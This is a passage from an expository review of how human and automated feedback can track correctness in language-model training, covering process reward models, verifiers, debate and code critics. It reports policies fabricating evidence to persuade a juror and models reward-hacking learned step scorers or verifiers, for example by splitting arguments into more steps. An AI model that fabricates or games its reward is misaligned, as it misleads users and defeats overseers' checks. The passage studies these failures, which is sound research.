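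Fabrication was linked to success in the courtroom task, but in the political study, telling a model to fabricate did not help it persuade people. A language model may be easier to fool with invented evidence than a person. The courtroom task also differs from RLHF because the prosecutor had to seek a conviction however weak the evidence. A model answering a question can choose which answer to argue for, and the correct one may be easier to defend. The courtroom task also had no one arguing for the defence, whereas in a debate a persuasive opponent can help the judge by exposing errors.

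The researchers then changed the reward to make dishonest tactics costly:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 - 0.3\,n$$

Here $n$ is the number of different improper tactics that a judge model found in the conversation. A new improper tactic now increases the reward only if it raises the juror's probability by more than 0.3. Combined with instructions that listed acceptable and unacceptable tactics, this penalty cut the use of improper tactics by more than half. The shift in the juror's probability still grew, but by only about 27 per cent for Qwen3-4B, compared with 76 per cent in the original run. Instructions alone helped at first, but their effect faded as training continued.

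Training on belief change also made the policy worse at recognising fabrications. Wei and colleagues gave the policy the evidence along with some invented claims, and asked whether the claims were true. Later versions of the policy accepted more of the invented claims, even when they were questioned outside the courtroom role. Further training made the policy almost perfect at this task, but it used about as many improper tactics as before. Fabrications still earned reward, whether or not the policy could recognise them.

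## Does reasoning improve when people mark each step?

People can also judge an answer one step at a time. A marker who must decide whether each step is correct can rely less on a general impression. Researchers have tried this approach, called process supervision, mostly in mathematics, where solutions divide fairly naturally into steps and most steps are plainly right or wrong.

### From marked steps to a score

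The best-known step marks come from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write each step of a solution on its own line. People marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, and neutral if it fell in between. For most of the data, they stopped marking a solution at its first negative step.

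In the wrong solution to the coat problem, the first step correctly gives 20 per cent of 80 as 16. The next step is wrong because it adds 16 to 80 to get the original price, so a marker would stop there. Someone comparing two whole answers might never look closely at that step.

A process reward model is a language model trained to predict such marks. It reads a solution and gives, after each step, a probability that the step is correct. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities:

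$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

Multiplying ten step scores of 0.95 gives a solution score of 0.60. Nine steps at 0.98 and one at 0.30 give 0.25, although the average step scores are close (0.95 and 0.91). Multiplying suits a chain of reasoning because one false step can ruin the conclusion. It also lowers the scores of longer solutions, since twenty steps at 0.95 give only 0.36. Scoring each solution by its weakest step would avoid this, but when Lightman and colleagues tried it, the results barely changed.

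Developers can use the score for best-of-N selection, which doesn't change the policy, or use the step scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, which does.

When people mark a step, they judge whether it is correct. A preference reward model is trained only on which of two answers people like better, so its scores have no fixed zero, whereas a step probability of 0.95 means that the step is probably right. If step marks improve reasoning, that is evidence for asking people what is correct, but not for asking them what they prefer.

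People can still get the marks wrong, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did when they missed most of the errors in assertive answers. To guard against this, Lightman and colleagues hired only labelers who agreed with the researchers' marks on at least 75 per cent of 30 trial questions, and kept testing them afterwards. They also showed labelers the correct final answer, so labelers could often tell that a solution was wrong before they found the mistake.

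### Grade-school problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) published the first thorough comparison of step feedback with final-answer feedback, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, counted wrong final answers, and had people check the working behind 200 right answers from each of the main models. One of those solutions gave the right number of face masks, 12, even though it stated that "there are 2 days in a day".

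This study gave step feedback either by training the model to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K or by training a process reward model on human marks. Annotators made these marks by comparing a model's solution with the reference solution and pointing out the first major mistake.

Final-answer feedback also took two forms. In one, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned to imitate those with the right answer. In the other, an outcome reward model learned to predict from the text whether a solution would end in the right answer.

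At test time, the model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. The table gives both kinds of error as percentages.

| Training of the policy | Selection | Wrong final answers | Flawed working among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
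| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

In the last two rows, the same reward model also guided the reinforcement learning.

Models trained only on final answers got nearly as many problems right as models that imitated human solutions, but their working was flawed much more often, a difference that grading only the final answers would mostly have missed. With majority voting, 19.8 per cent of their right answers had flawed working, compared with 11.4 per cent for the models that imitated human solutions.

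The human marks added little. With the imitation-trained policy, replacing the outcome reward model with the process reward model lowered the rate of flawed working from 4.4 to 3.5 per cent. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model had learned to judge steps without any step marks. Its predictions matched the human marks on 85 per cent of steps, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the final answer to check it.

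This also explains how training without step marks could still produce sound working. One policy was given only five worked examples, in its prompt, and was then trained against an outcome reward model. The working was flawed in 5.5 per cent of its right answers. Uesato and colleagues conclude that sound working requires either step feedback or a reward model that imitates it.

Human marks may have had too little influence in this test to show a benefit. The process reward model learned from only 1,560 marked solutions and started as a copy of the outcome reward model, which had learned from 96 solutions to each training problem. So the test compared final-answer labels alone with final-answer labels plus a few human marks.

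The paper's headline result, a fall in reasoning errors among correct answers from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent, is even weaker evidence about the effect of human marks. The 14.0 per cent comes from an earlier and much larger model, Google's PaLM 540B, which had only been given examples in its prompt. The 3.4 per cent comes from the policy that imitated human solutions and then trained against the outcome reward model. Its training used human-written steps but no human marks on the model's own steps.

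The error rates are also uncertain because the annotators often disagreed about whether a step was wrong, even in grade-school arithmetic. The 4.4 per cent is an average over raters. It would be 0.6 per cent if a solution counted as flawed only when both raters saw a mistake, and 8.3 per cent if one rater was enough.

### Eight hundred thousand marks

Lightman and colleagues tested step marks on a much larger scale and on harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. A model fine-tuned from the GPT-4 base model wrote the solutions. To make the best use of the labelers' time, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that reached a wrong answer but were rated highly by the current process reward model. They then retrained the reward model on the new marks and repeated the procedure.

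For the test, the model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 other MATH problems. The solution that the process reward model ranked highest had the right final answer 78.2 per cent of the time. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, and it fell further behind the process reward model as the number of solutions increased. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model's choices got slightly worse with more solutions, because a larger set was more likely to include a wrong solution that it scored too highly.

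The process reward model also did better on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent to be in the GPT-4 base model's training data. It selected a correct answer for 72.9 per cent of them, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for majority voting.

In these comparisons, the gap between the two reward models combines the effect of step marks with differences in the number of training solutions, how the researchers chose them, and the accuracy of the labels. The outcome reward model trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, roughly ten times as much data as the process reward model had. The process reward model trained on solutions chosen for being deceptive, and only 14 per cent of them ended in the right answer. The outcome labels were also less accurate, because a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning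 still counted as correct.

To separate these effects, the researchers ran a second experiment with smaller models. Human marks for every condition would have cost too much, so the large process reward model took the labelers' place. Three series of small reward models learned from identical solutions with different labels:

| Label | What the small reward model learned from it |
|---|---|
| Large model's verdict on each step | Where the first mistake is, if there is one |
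| Large model's verdict on the whole solution | Whether there is a mistake anywhere |
| Check of the final answer | Whether the answer is right |

The reward models trained on step labels chose right answers most often at every amount of training data. Those trained on the large model's verdict on the whole solution came next, and those trained on the answer check came last.

The comparison between step labels and whole-solution labels is the most informative because both came from the same judge, and the step labels added only the position of the mistake. If a ten-step solution fails at step seven, a whole-solution label shows only that something is wrong, and the reward model has to learn what from many such examples. Step labels also show that the first six steps were sound.

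This experiment shows that knowing where the mistakes are helps, provided the labels are reasonably consistent. A model supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well ordinary people's labels would have worked.

Lightman and colleagues also think the amount of data explains why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers. In the small-scale results, a little step supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and step supervision did better only when there was more of it.

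Neither experiment shows that step marks made a policy reason better, because the model that wrote the solutions stayed the same and the reward models only chose among its attempts. On one trigonometry problem, the process reward model picked out a correct solution even though only 0.1 per cent of the attempts, or about two of the 1,860, were correct. The reward model's checking was impressive, but the model that wrote the solutions would still have failed almost every time on its own.

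The researchers also graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so they didn't measure how many had sound working. The process reward model could accept wrong solutions too. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag, which holds one ball of each of five colours, into Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. One solution the reward model accepted counted five ways for this to happen and got 1/6. There are ten, because Bob can return either of two balls of the same colour, so the correct answer is 1/3.

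### Marks without people

Human marking is expensive, and *StepWiser* (2025) describes it as generally infeasible for larger, more varied and harder sets of problems. Most later researchers have therefore looked for ways to label steps automatically. A common method, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) credits to the earlier project Math-Shepherd, uses problems with known answers. A model takes the solution up to a given step and finishes it several times. If some of these attempts reach the right answer, the step counts as correct.

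The labeling work grows with the number of steps, but in a wrong solution, labelers only need to find the first mistake. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how a system called OmegaPRM finds it faster with a binary search. The system first checks whether the model can still reach the right answer from the middle of the solution. If it can, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first. For a solution with 16 steps, this takes four checks instead of 16.

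These labels measure whether the model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. Suppose the model finishes the solution eight times from each step, and the step is labelled correct if any attempt succeeds. If the model recovers from a wrong step in one attempt out of five, that step has an 83 per cent chance of being labelled correct. On a problem so hard that the model succeeds in only 5 per cent of attempts after a correct step, that step has a 66 per cent chance of being labelled wrong. The labels should therefore be least accurate on hard problems.

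A comparison by Alibaba's Qwen team, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), supports this. The team trained 7-billion-parameter process reward models on labels from repeated attempts, from a language model that judged each step, and from the people who marked PRM800K. They tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, and is low if either accuracy is low. They also had each model choose the best of eight solutions to each problem in seven mathematics tests.

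| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | Finding errors (ProcessBench) | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Repeated attempts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Majority vote, no reward model | – | – | 66.2 |

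The reward model trained on human marks was the best overall at finding errors, although it had the least data. The model trained on Qwen's repeated attempts scored higher on GSM8K, the easiest part of ProcessBench (74.0 against 68.2), but much lower on Omni-MATH, the hardest part (19.8 against 44.3).

PRM800K also has different problems and solutions by a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human judgement. The two rows that share the Qwen data are a fairer test, and in those the judge model's labels were better than the labels from repeated attempts. Combining the two methods worked better still. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which both methods agreed about the location of the error, and the 7-billion-parameter reward model they trained on this filtered data and released scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. So automatic labels can produce a better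 error-finder than PRM800K did, at least for a reward model of this size.

None of the four reward models in the table beat majority voting at choosing right answers, and the one trained on human marks did worse than two of the others. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, reports that automatic labels produced by tree search gave better results than human annotations in mathematical problem solving. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Qwen results, since a reward model can be good at picking right answers but poor at finding wrong steps.

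Qwen's 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model chose right answers 68.9 per cent of the time, and its process reward model of the same size did so 69.3 per cent of the time. On ProcessBench, however, they scored 38.9 and 78.3. Step labels added almost nothing here for someone who needs only the final number, but they made a large difference for someone who will rely on the working.

The hardest cases are solutions that reach the right answer despite a flawed step, because a check of the final answer always rewards them. ProcessBench includes 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. A reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels found the error in 1.2 per cent of them, and the one trained on human marks found it in 28.2 per cent. Qwen's released reward models found it in 56.0 per cent with 7 billion parameters and 64.5 per cent with 72 billion.

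General-purpose models can be better at checking reasoning steps than specialised ones. In the Qwen tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when simply asked to check the steps. *PRMBench* (2025), a similar benchmark, also found that the best open process reward models did worse than leading general-purpose models. The best model at the time scored 68.8, while people scored 83.8.

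Researchers have since trained process reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that this helps most on difficult problems. But once such a model has labeled one step wrong, it is more likely to label later steps wrong.

### Step scores as a training reward

To improve the policy itself, developers have to reward it for sound steps during training. GRPO has a version for this. A process reward model scores every step of every answer in the group, and the algorithm adjusts these scores for their mean and standard deviation, as it does with whole-answer rewards. The advantage of a token is then the sum of the resulting scores $\tilde r$ for its own step and all later ones:

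$$A_{\text{step } j} = \tilde r_j + \tilde r_{j+1} + \cdots + \tilde r_n$$

Suppose a solution has four steps with scores of 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and −1.0. Each step's advantage is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so the advantages are −1.5, −2.0, −2.5 and −1.0. The third step, where the solution goes wrong, gets the largest penalty, while checking only the final answer would have penalised all four equally. But the two sound steps before it also get a penalty, because their totals include the negative scores that follow.

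In 2024, DeepSeek's researchers found that a 1.3-billion-parameter model did better with step rewards than with a single score for the whole solution. Their reward models learned from automatic labels, so the result supports detailed feedback in general but provides little evidence about human marks.

DeepSeek-AI nevertheless gave up process reward models early in its work on R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project from its technical report, lists the reasons. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. A learned process reward model also led to reward hacking, and retraining it added to the work.

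The formula shows one way reward hacking could happen. If every sound step scores 0.5, the first step of a four-step solution has an advantage of 2. Splitting the same argument into eight steps doubles that to 4, so the policy can gain by writing more, easier steps. Developers can correct for this, but the policy may learn other exploits during training.

Long reasoning also makes errors harder to define. R1 often abandons a failing approach and starts again. A rule that stops at the first wrong step would reject a solution that later corrects the mistake, even though correcting mistakes is useful. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) proposes a compromise between rewarding the final answer, which penalises every step of a failed solution, and rewarding each step, which requires a model that can locate errors precisely. The method still penalises some correct steps.

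R1-Zero produced millions of long answers during training, far too many for people to mark. A reward model trained on human marks would have had to score them instead, and DeepSeek-AI's experience suggests that the policy would have learned to exploit that model's weaknesses. DeepSeek-AI didn't report a controlled comparison, so its decision not to use step rewards shows only that they were impractical for that project at that time.

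*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes PRIME, a method that gets around the retraining problem. PRIME derives step rewards from final-answer labels and keeps updating its reward model on the policy's latest answers. But PRIME and the repeated-attempts method both need a known final answer, so neither can be used for a proof, where the answer is the argument itself.

### Experts who score whole proofs

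DeepSeek-AI returned to human judgement when it trained a model to write proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding final answers had made models prone to produce invalid proofs and label them correct. They asked mathematical experts to score whole proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The experts had to follow the steps to give a score, though they did not mark each one.

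The researchers then trained a verifier, a language model that lists a proof's faults before scoring it. If the experts gave a score of $s$ and the verifier gave $s'$, its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$. The verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while listing faults that weren't there. To prevent this, experts also rated the verifier's lists of faults, and the researchers trained a second model on those ratings to check whether the faults were real. With this check in the reward, the average quality of the lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The second model also produced these quality ratings, so they may be somewhat too high.

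Next, the verifier's scores became the reward for a model that wrote proofs. That model also had to assess its own work, and its reward combined the two:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gave itself, and $m$, between 0 and 1, measures whether the model's stated reasons are sound. If the model gives a fatally flawed proof a perfect score, it earns nothing. If it correctly reports the flaw, it earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. Unlike an ordinary answer check, this reward favors reporting a failed proof over claiming that it succeeded.

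As the proofs improved, their faults became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers replaced the experts with an automatic procedure. The verifier reviewed each proof many times, and further checks tested whether any faults it reported were real. A proof received a low score if these checks confirmed enough of the harshest reviews, and a score of 1 if no review found a real fault. Shao, Luo and colleagues say that the automatic scores agreed well with expert judgement.

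Repeated checking works well for flaws that the verifier sometimes notices. If it has a 10 per cent chance of spotting a flaw on each attempt, it will miss the flaw in all 64 attempts for only about one in 850 flawed proofs. If it can never spot the flaw, more attempts don't help, and training will reward the flawed proofs. Wen and colleagues found the same problem with human raters, though the verifier is a much more capable judge.

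Experts graded the model's best proofs for three competitions. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. To get these results, the model wrote at least 64 proofs for each problem, checked each proof 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

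This is the best evidence in this area that human judgements of correctness can help train a model to reason soundly, since experts graded the arguments and not just the final answers. But the researchers didn't train the same model without the expert scores, so we can't tell how much the scores contributed. In another test, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 competition-style problems, but the results were judged by its own verifier, whose standards it had been trained to meet.

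### Law and medicine

Uesato and colleagues expect feedback on each step to matter more outside mathematics. In mathematics, a wrong step usually spoils the final answer, so rewarding right answers also discourages wrong steps. In other fields, a bad step can make the outcome look better, for example when manipulating a user makes them more satisfied. If they are right, marking each step could help more in law or medicine than the near tie on GSM8K suggests.

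Uesato and colleagues also argue that step feedback could reduce the incentive to influence the people who give it. An assistant rewarded for a user's final satisfaction can gain by changing what the user wants. If people judge each action as it happens, later changes in their views don't affect the reward for that action. They present this as an untested argument. Even if it is right, markers can still mistakenly approve a step that is persuasive but wrong.

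*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) calls it an open question whether models trained on step marks in mathematics can find errors in fields such as medicine, law and biology. It also provides long answers in medicine, science and other subjects in which experts identified the errors, so researchers can now test this for medicine. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) describes its process reward model for long chains of thought as tailored to fields with well-structured logic, such as mathematics and science.

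The product score would often be wrong for legal arguments. A lawyer may offer three independent reasons why a contract is void, any one of which would be enough. If their probabilities of being correct are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.32, but the probability that at least one is correct is over 0.99. A policy trained on the product would learn to leave out the third reason, even though it can only strengthen the case.

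In medicine, a sensible step can lead to a wrong conclusion. A doctor who suspects a heart problem because a patient's chest hurts during exercise is reasoning well, even if the cause turns out to be a strained muscle. Markers would have to judge whether each step was reasonable given the evidence available at the time, and specialists may disagree about that more often than mathematicians disagree about algebra.

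Automatic labels wouldn't solve this. Many legal questions have no answer key to work backwards from. Medical exams do, but their questions are often multiple choice. With four options and eight attempts, random guessing would find the right answer at least once 90 per cent of the time, so nearly every step would count as correct.

Scoring whole answers against written criteria, as DeepSeek-AI's experts did with proofs, may therefore be easier to adapt than marking each step. But a proof contains everything a mathematician needs to check it, whereas a legal opinion depends on what the cited cases decided and a diagnosis depends on the patient. Experts in law and medicine would need access to those facts and time to look them up.

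## What makes human feedback follow correctness more closely?

The experts who scored DeepSeek-AI's proofs could follow every argument. Most raters can't, but developers can help them find errors, ask them different questions, or train models to write answers that are easier to check. Developers can also improve the reward model that stands in for the raters. Each method should be evaluated by whether it makes the judges, or the models trained on their verdicts, more accurate.

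### An opponent who points out errors

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Each model can win by exposing errors in the other's argument. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on difficult two-option questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues used. Only the debaters could see the story. A tool marked their quotations as verified when they matched the text.

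For comparison, judges also questioned a single model, the "consultant", which argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Help for the judge | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People gained 28 points over no help when they had both a consultant and an opponent. The consultant's arguments and quotations account for 18 of those points, and the opponent for the other 10. Language models gained far more from the opponent. With only a consultant, they did little better than chance. The reward models in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment were in roughly the same position, since they scored arguments without the story.

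Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive without training them. They sampled several arguments and kept the one that another model rated most convincing, or had models revise their arguments after criticism. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

The reason is clearest in terms of Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a measure of skill. If $E_C$ is a debater's rating when it defends the correct answer and $E_I$ its rating when it defends the incorrect one, then the chance that the judge picks correctly in a debate between two copies of the model is

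$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_C - E_I)/400}}$$

Accuracy depends only on the gap between the two sides' ratings. A gap of 200 points gives an accuracy of 76 per cent. If a model becomes equally more persuasive on both sides, accuracy stays the same. In these experiments the gap widened as the debaters became more persuasive, so the truth was easier to defend.

A consultant has no opponent to cancel its gains. If judges accept a share $T$ of its correct answers and $F$ of its incorrect ones, their accuracy is

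$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,T + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - F)$$

If extra persuasiveness raises $T$ from 85 to 90 per cent and $F$ from 50 to 70 per cent, accuracy falls from 67.5 to 60 per cent. If the consultant always persuades the judge, accuracy is 50 per cent. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers, so selecting for persuasion mostly improves their arguments for wrong ones.

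*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is much like a judge with a consultant. But the experiment assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time, unlike an ordinary chatbot, so it probably exaggerates how often users face a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

The debate result also depends heavily on the quotation tool. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to check. When people chose the wrong answer in a debate, the usual cause was a weak argument for the correct one, often with badly chosen quotations. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

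### Debate beyond the reading test

Debate has not always helped in other studies. Khan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which debates of one or two turns did not help people answer difficult reading questions. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges on several kinds of task. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate did better on tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but had mixed results on the others.

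In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate (p = 0.028). With a consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within chance. The people who saw debates started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but the rise there, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, had a p-value of 1.0, so it doesn't support the claim. As the title states, weaker AI judges did not improve, which is a problem for training because a model usually does the judging there.

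*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines when AI judges benefit from debate, using code and logic problems that a program can check. One model proposed an answer and another criticised it. Debate beat consultancy for three of five pairings of debater and judge and had no effect for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a benefit, judges checked much less after the critic responded. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit with less computation.

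### Critiques of code

OpenAI also gave its human raters a single critique. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model, CriticGPT, to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs that other contractors had deliberately inserted than they did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reviewers' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, then to the difficulty of the bugs.

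Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than reviewers working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. CriticGPT invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. Reviewers who started from its comments removed some of these mistakes, but still made them more often than reviewers working alone.

When most code is sound, a critic that invents bugs can lead raters to reject many good programs. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a serious bug, and a critic reports serious bugs in 18 of those 20 and in 20 of the 80 sound programs. A rater who believed every report would reject more sound programs than faulty ones. McAleese and colleagues could make their critic report more or fewer problems by changing how they selected its critiques, but when it caught more real bugs, it also invented more. They do not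 know which balance would be best for training.

They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the critique, and 24 per cent of the time agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers as severely. These figures can't be compared directly, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. If it had reported problems in a third of all answers, 24 per cent of those would be 8 per cent of the total. Some raters may also have agreed with the critic about problems that didn't exist.

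McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the assisted ratings. They assume that catching more bugs would produce better models, but warn that critics could replace raters' biases with new ones. A bias that all raters take from the same critic would be especially easy for a policy to exploit, because it would not average out across raters.

### What raters know and what they are asked

OpenAI trained CriticGPT itself with RLHF, using contractors' ratings of its critiques. A rater who can't find a bug also can't tell whether a critique has found it, so OpenAI had each contractor insert a bug into a program and then compare critiques of that program. The contractor therefore knew what a good critique should mention.

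Comparing critiques of code with deliberately inserted bugs worked much better than comparing critiques of unaltered code. Raters agreed with one another more when they had a description of a known bug, and critics trained without the altered code did far worse in automatic evaluations. CriticGPT found more of the naturally occurring bugs and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. Human preferences therefore improved a model's ability to find errors, at least when most of the raters already knew where an error was. The method is limited to errors that people can think of and insert, and OpenAI's researchers note that inserted errors differ from the mistakes models naturally make.

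The contractors also answered separate questions about whether a critique caught the known bug, missed other serious problems, or invented problems. Such a list of criteria, called a rubric, can keep a rater's general impression from determining every answer, but it can't give the rater knowledge they lack. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers also answered a separate question about factual errors, and they still missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

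A rubric's value also depends on how developers combine the items. Instead of taking a plain average, they can count the other items only if the answer is correct:

$$\text{score} = C\,(1 + \lambda Q)$$

Here $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $Q$ is the average mark for the other qualities, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is their weight. A clumsy correct answer then scores at least 1, while an elegant wrong one scores 0. Hu and colleagues used a similar condition when they trained a reward model to look up facts, giving it credit for choosing suitable search tools only if its final verdict was right. When they removed the condition, the model learned to search far more than it needed to, because searching earned credit even when the verdict was wrong. A rubric with this condition still fails if the rater misjudges whether the answer is correct.

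Developers can also collect hindsight feedback, which means asking for the rating after the user has seen how the answer turned out. The users who liked a false booking confirmation in Williams and colleagues' experiment would presumably have rated it lower after arriving without a ticket. However, this feedback takes longer to collect, and many users never report back. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, so good medical advice can precede a bad result. A language model can simulate the outcome instead, but then the ratings are only as good as the simulation. People may also forgive a falsehood they know about, as many did in Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' experiment.

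### Reward models that work through the problem

An ordinary reward model scores an answer without writing out any reasoning. Aggarwal and colleagues compared such models with language models that reason about an answer before scoring it. They used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers are too complicated for a simple rule to check. The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

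| Source of the reward | Had the reference answer | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 35.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, no written reasoning | no | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasons first | no | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasons first | no | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasons first | no | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | no | 43.4% |
| math-verify, a rule-based checker | yes | 35.7% |
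| Qwen3-32B, reasons first | yes | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | yes | 43.2% |

Much of the reasoning judges' lead over conventional reward models comes from using a stronger model as the judge. The Skywork model is built on Llama 3.1 8B, and when a Llama model of the same size reasoned before scoring, the policy did no better than with Skywork. Writing out the reasoning helps only if the judge reasons well. The small Qwen3 model produced a gain when it judged its own answers, but training it as a judge added nothing.

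These results are unlikely to be due to the ability of Qwen policies to improve with almost any reward, which the experiments with random rewards showed. Several of the rewards hardly helped, and another conventional reward model, Athene-RM-8B, lowered accuracy to 29.8 per cent.

Reference answers made Qwen3-32B about 16 points more accurate as a judge, but surprisingly, the policies trained with and without them performed almost equally well. The competition tests are small enough that a modest difference could go undetected. The extra mistakes the judge made without reference answers may also have been scattered, so the policy had no consistent error to learn from.

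Training with a flawed judge can also leave a model worse than before. In a separate experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base using different checkers to compare its answers with the reference. With a large language model as the checker, the policy's average score over several benchmarks rose from 13.3 to 31.8 per cent. With general-verifier, an existing small model trained for this purpose, it fell to 9.5 per cent. Yet general-verifier had matched human labels in 83 per cent of the disputed cases that Aggarwal and colleagues collected. When it erred there, it mostly accepted wrong answers, and a policy could have learned to produce more of those.

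The rule-based checker did poorly in the table because the researchers had picked problems it couldn't handle. On problems with simpler answers, it brought the policy to 39.6 per cent, close to the 40.9 per cent reached with the trained judge and a reference answer, so the judge adds little when answers are plain numbers.

The trained judge also needs a lot of compute. It was about 19 times the size of the policy, and training it took 128 high-end processors. It had to learn from the answers of the same policy it would judge. Judges trained on answers from two other models produced policies that scored 41.1 and 40.4 per cent, slightly worse than with the untrained Qwen3-32B as judge. Comparing answers in pairs takes even more compute. With eight answers to a prompt, comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 judgements, while scoring each answer separately takes eight.

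A larger language model labelled the trained judge's examples as correct or incorrect, so the judge did not learn from human preferences. The method's improvement over human feedback in mathematics comes largely from replacing that feedback.

### Reward models that look things up

For factual answers, a judge may need evidence more than reasoning. Hu and colleagues' reward model, OpenReward, can search Wikipedia, arXiv and medical papers before comparing two long answers. On their three test sets, it picked the answer written with access to a relevant document in 91.3 per cent of comparisons, against 68.0 per cent for a model trained on the same 27,000 pairs without search.

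OpenReward's test pairs came from the same procedure as its training pairs, so it may have learned to recognise document-based answers as well as to check facts. It scored 79.4 and 77.7 per cent on two general preference benchmarks.

The effect on a policy was much smaller. Hu and colleagues used OpenReward to choose preferred and rejected answers, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO.

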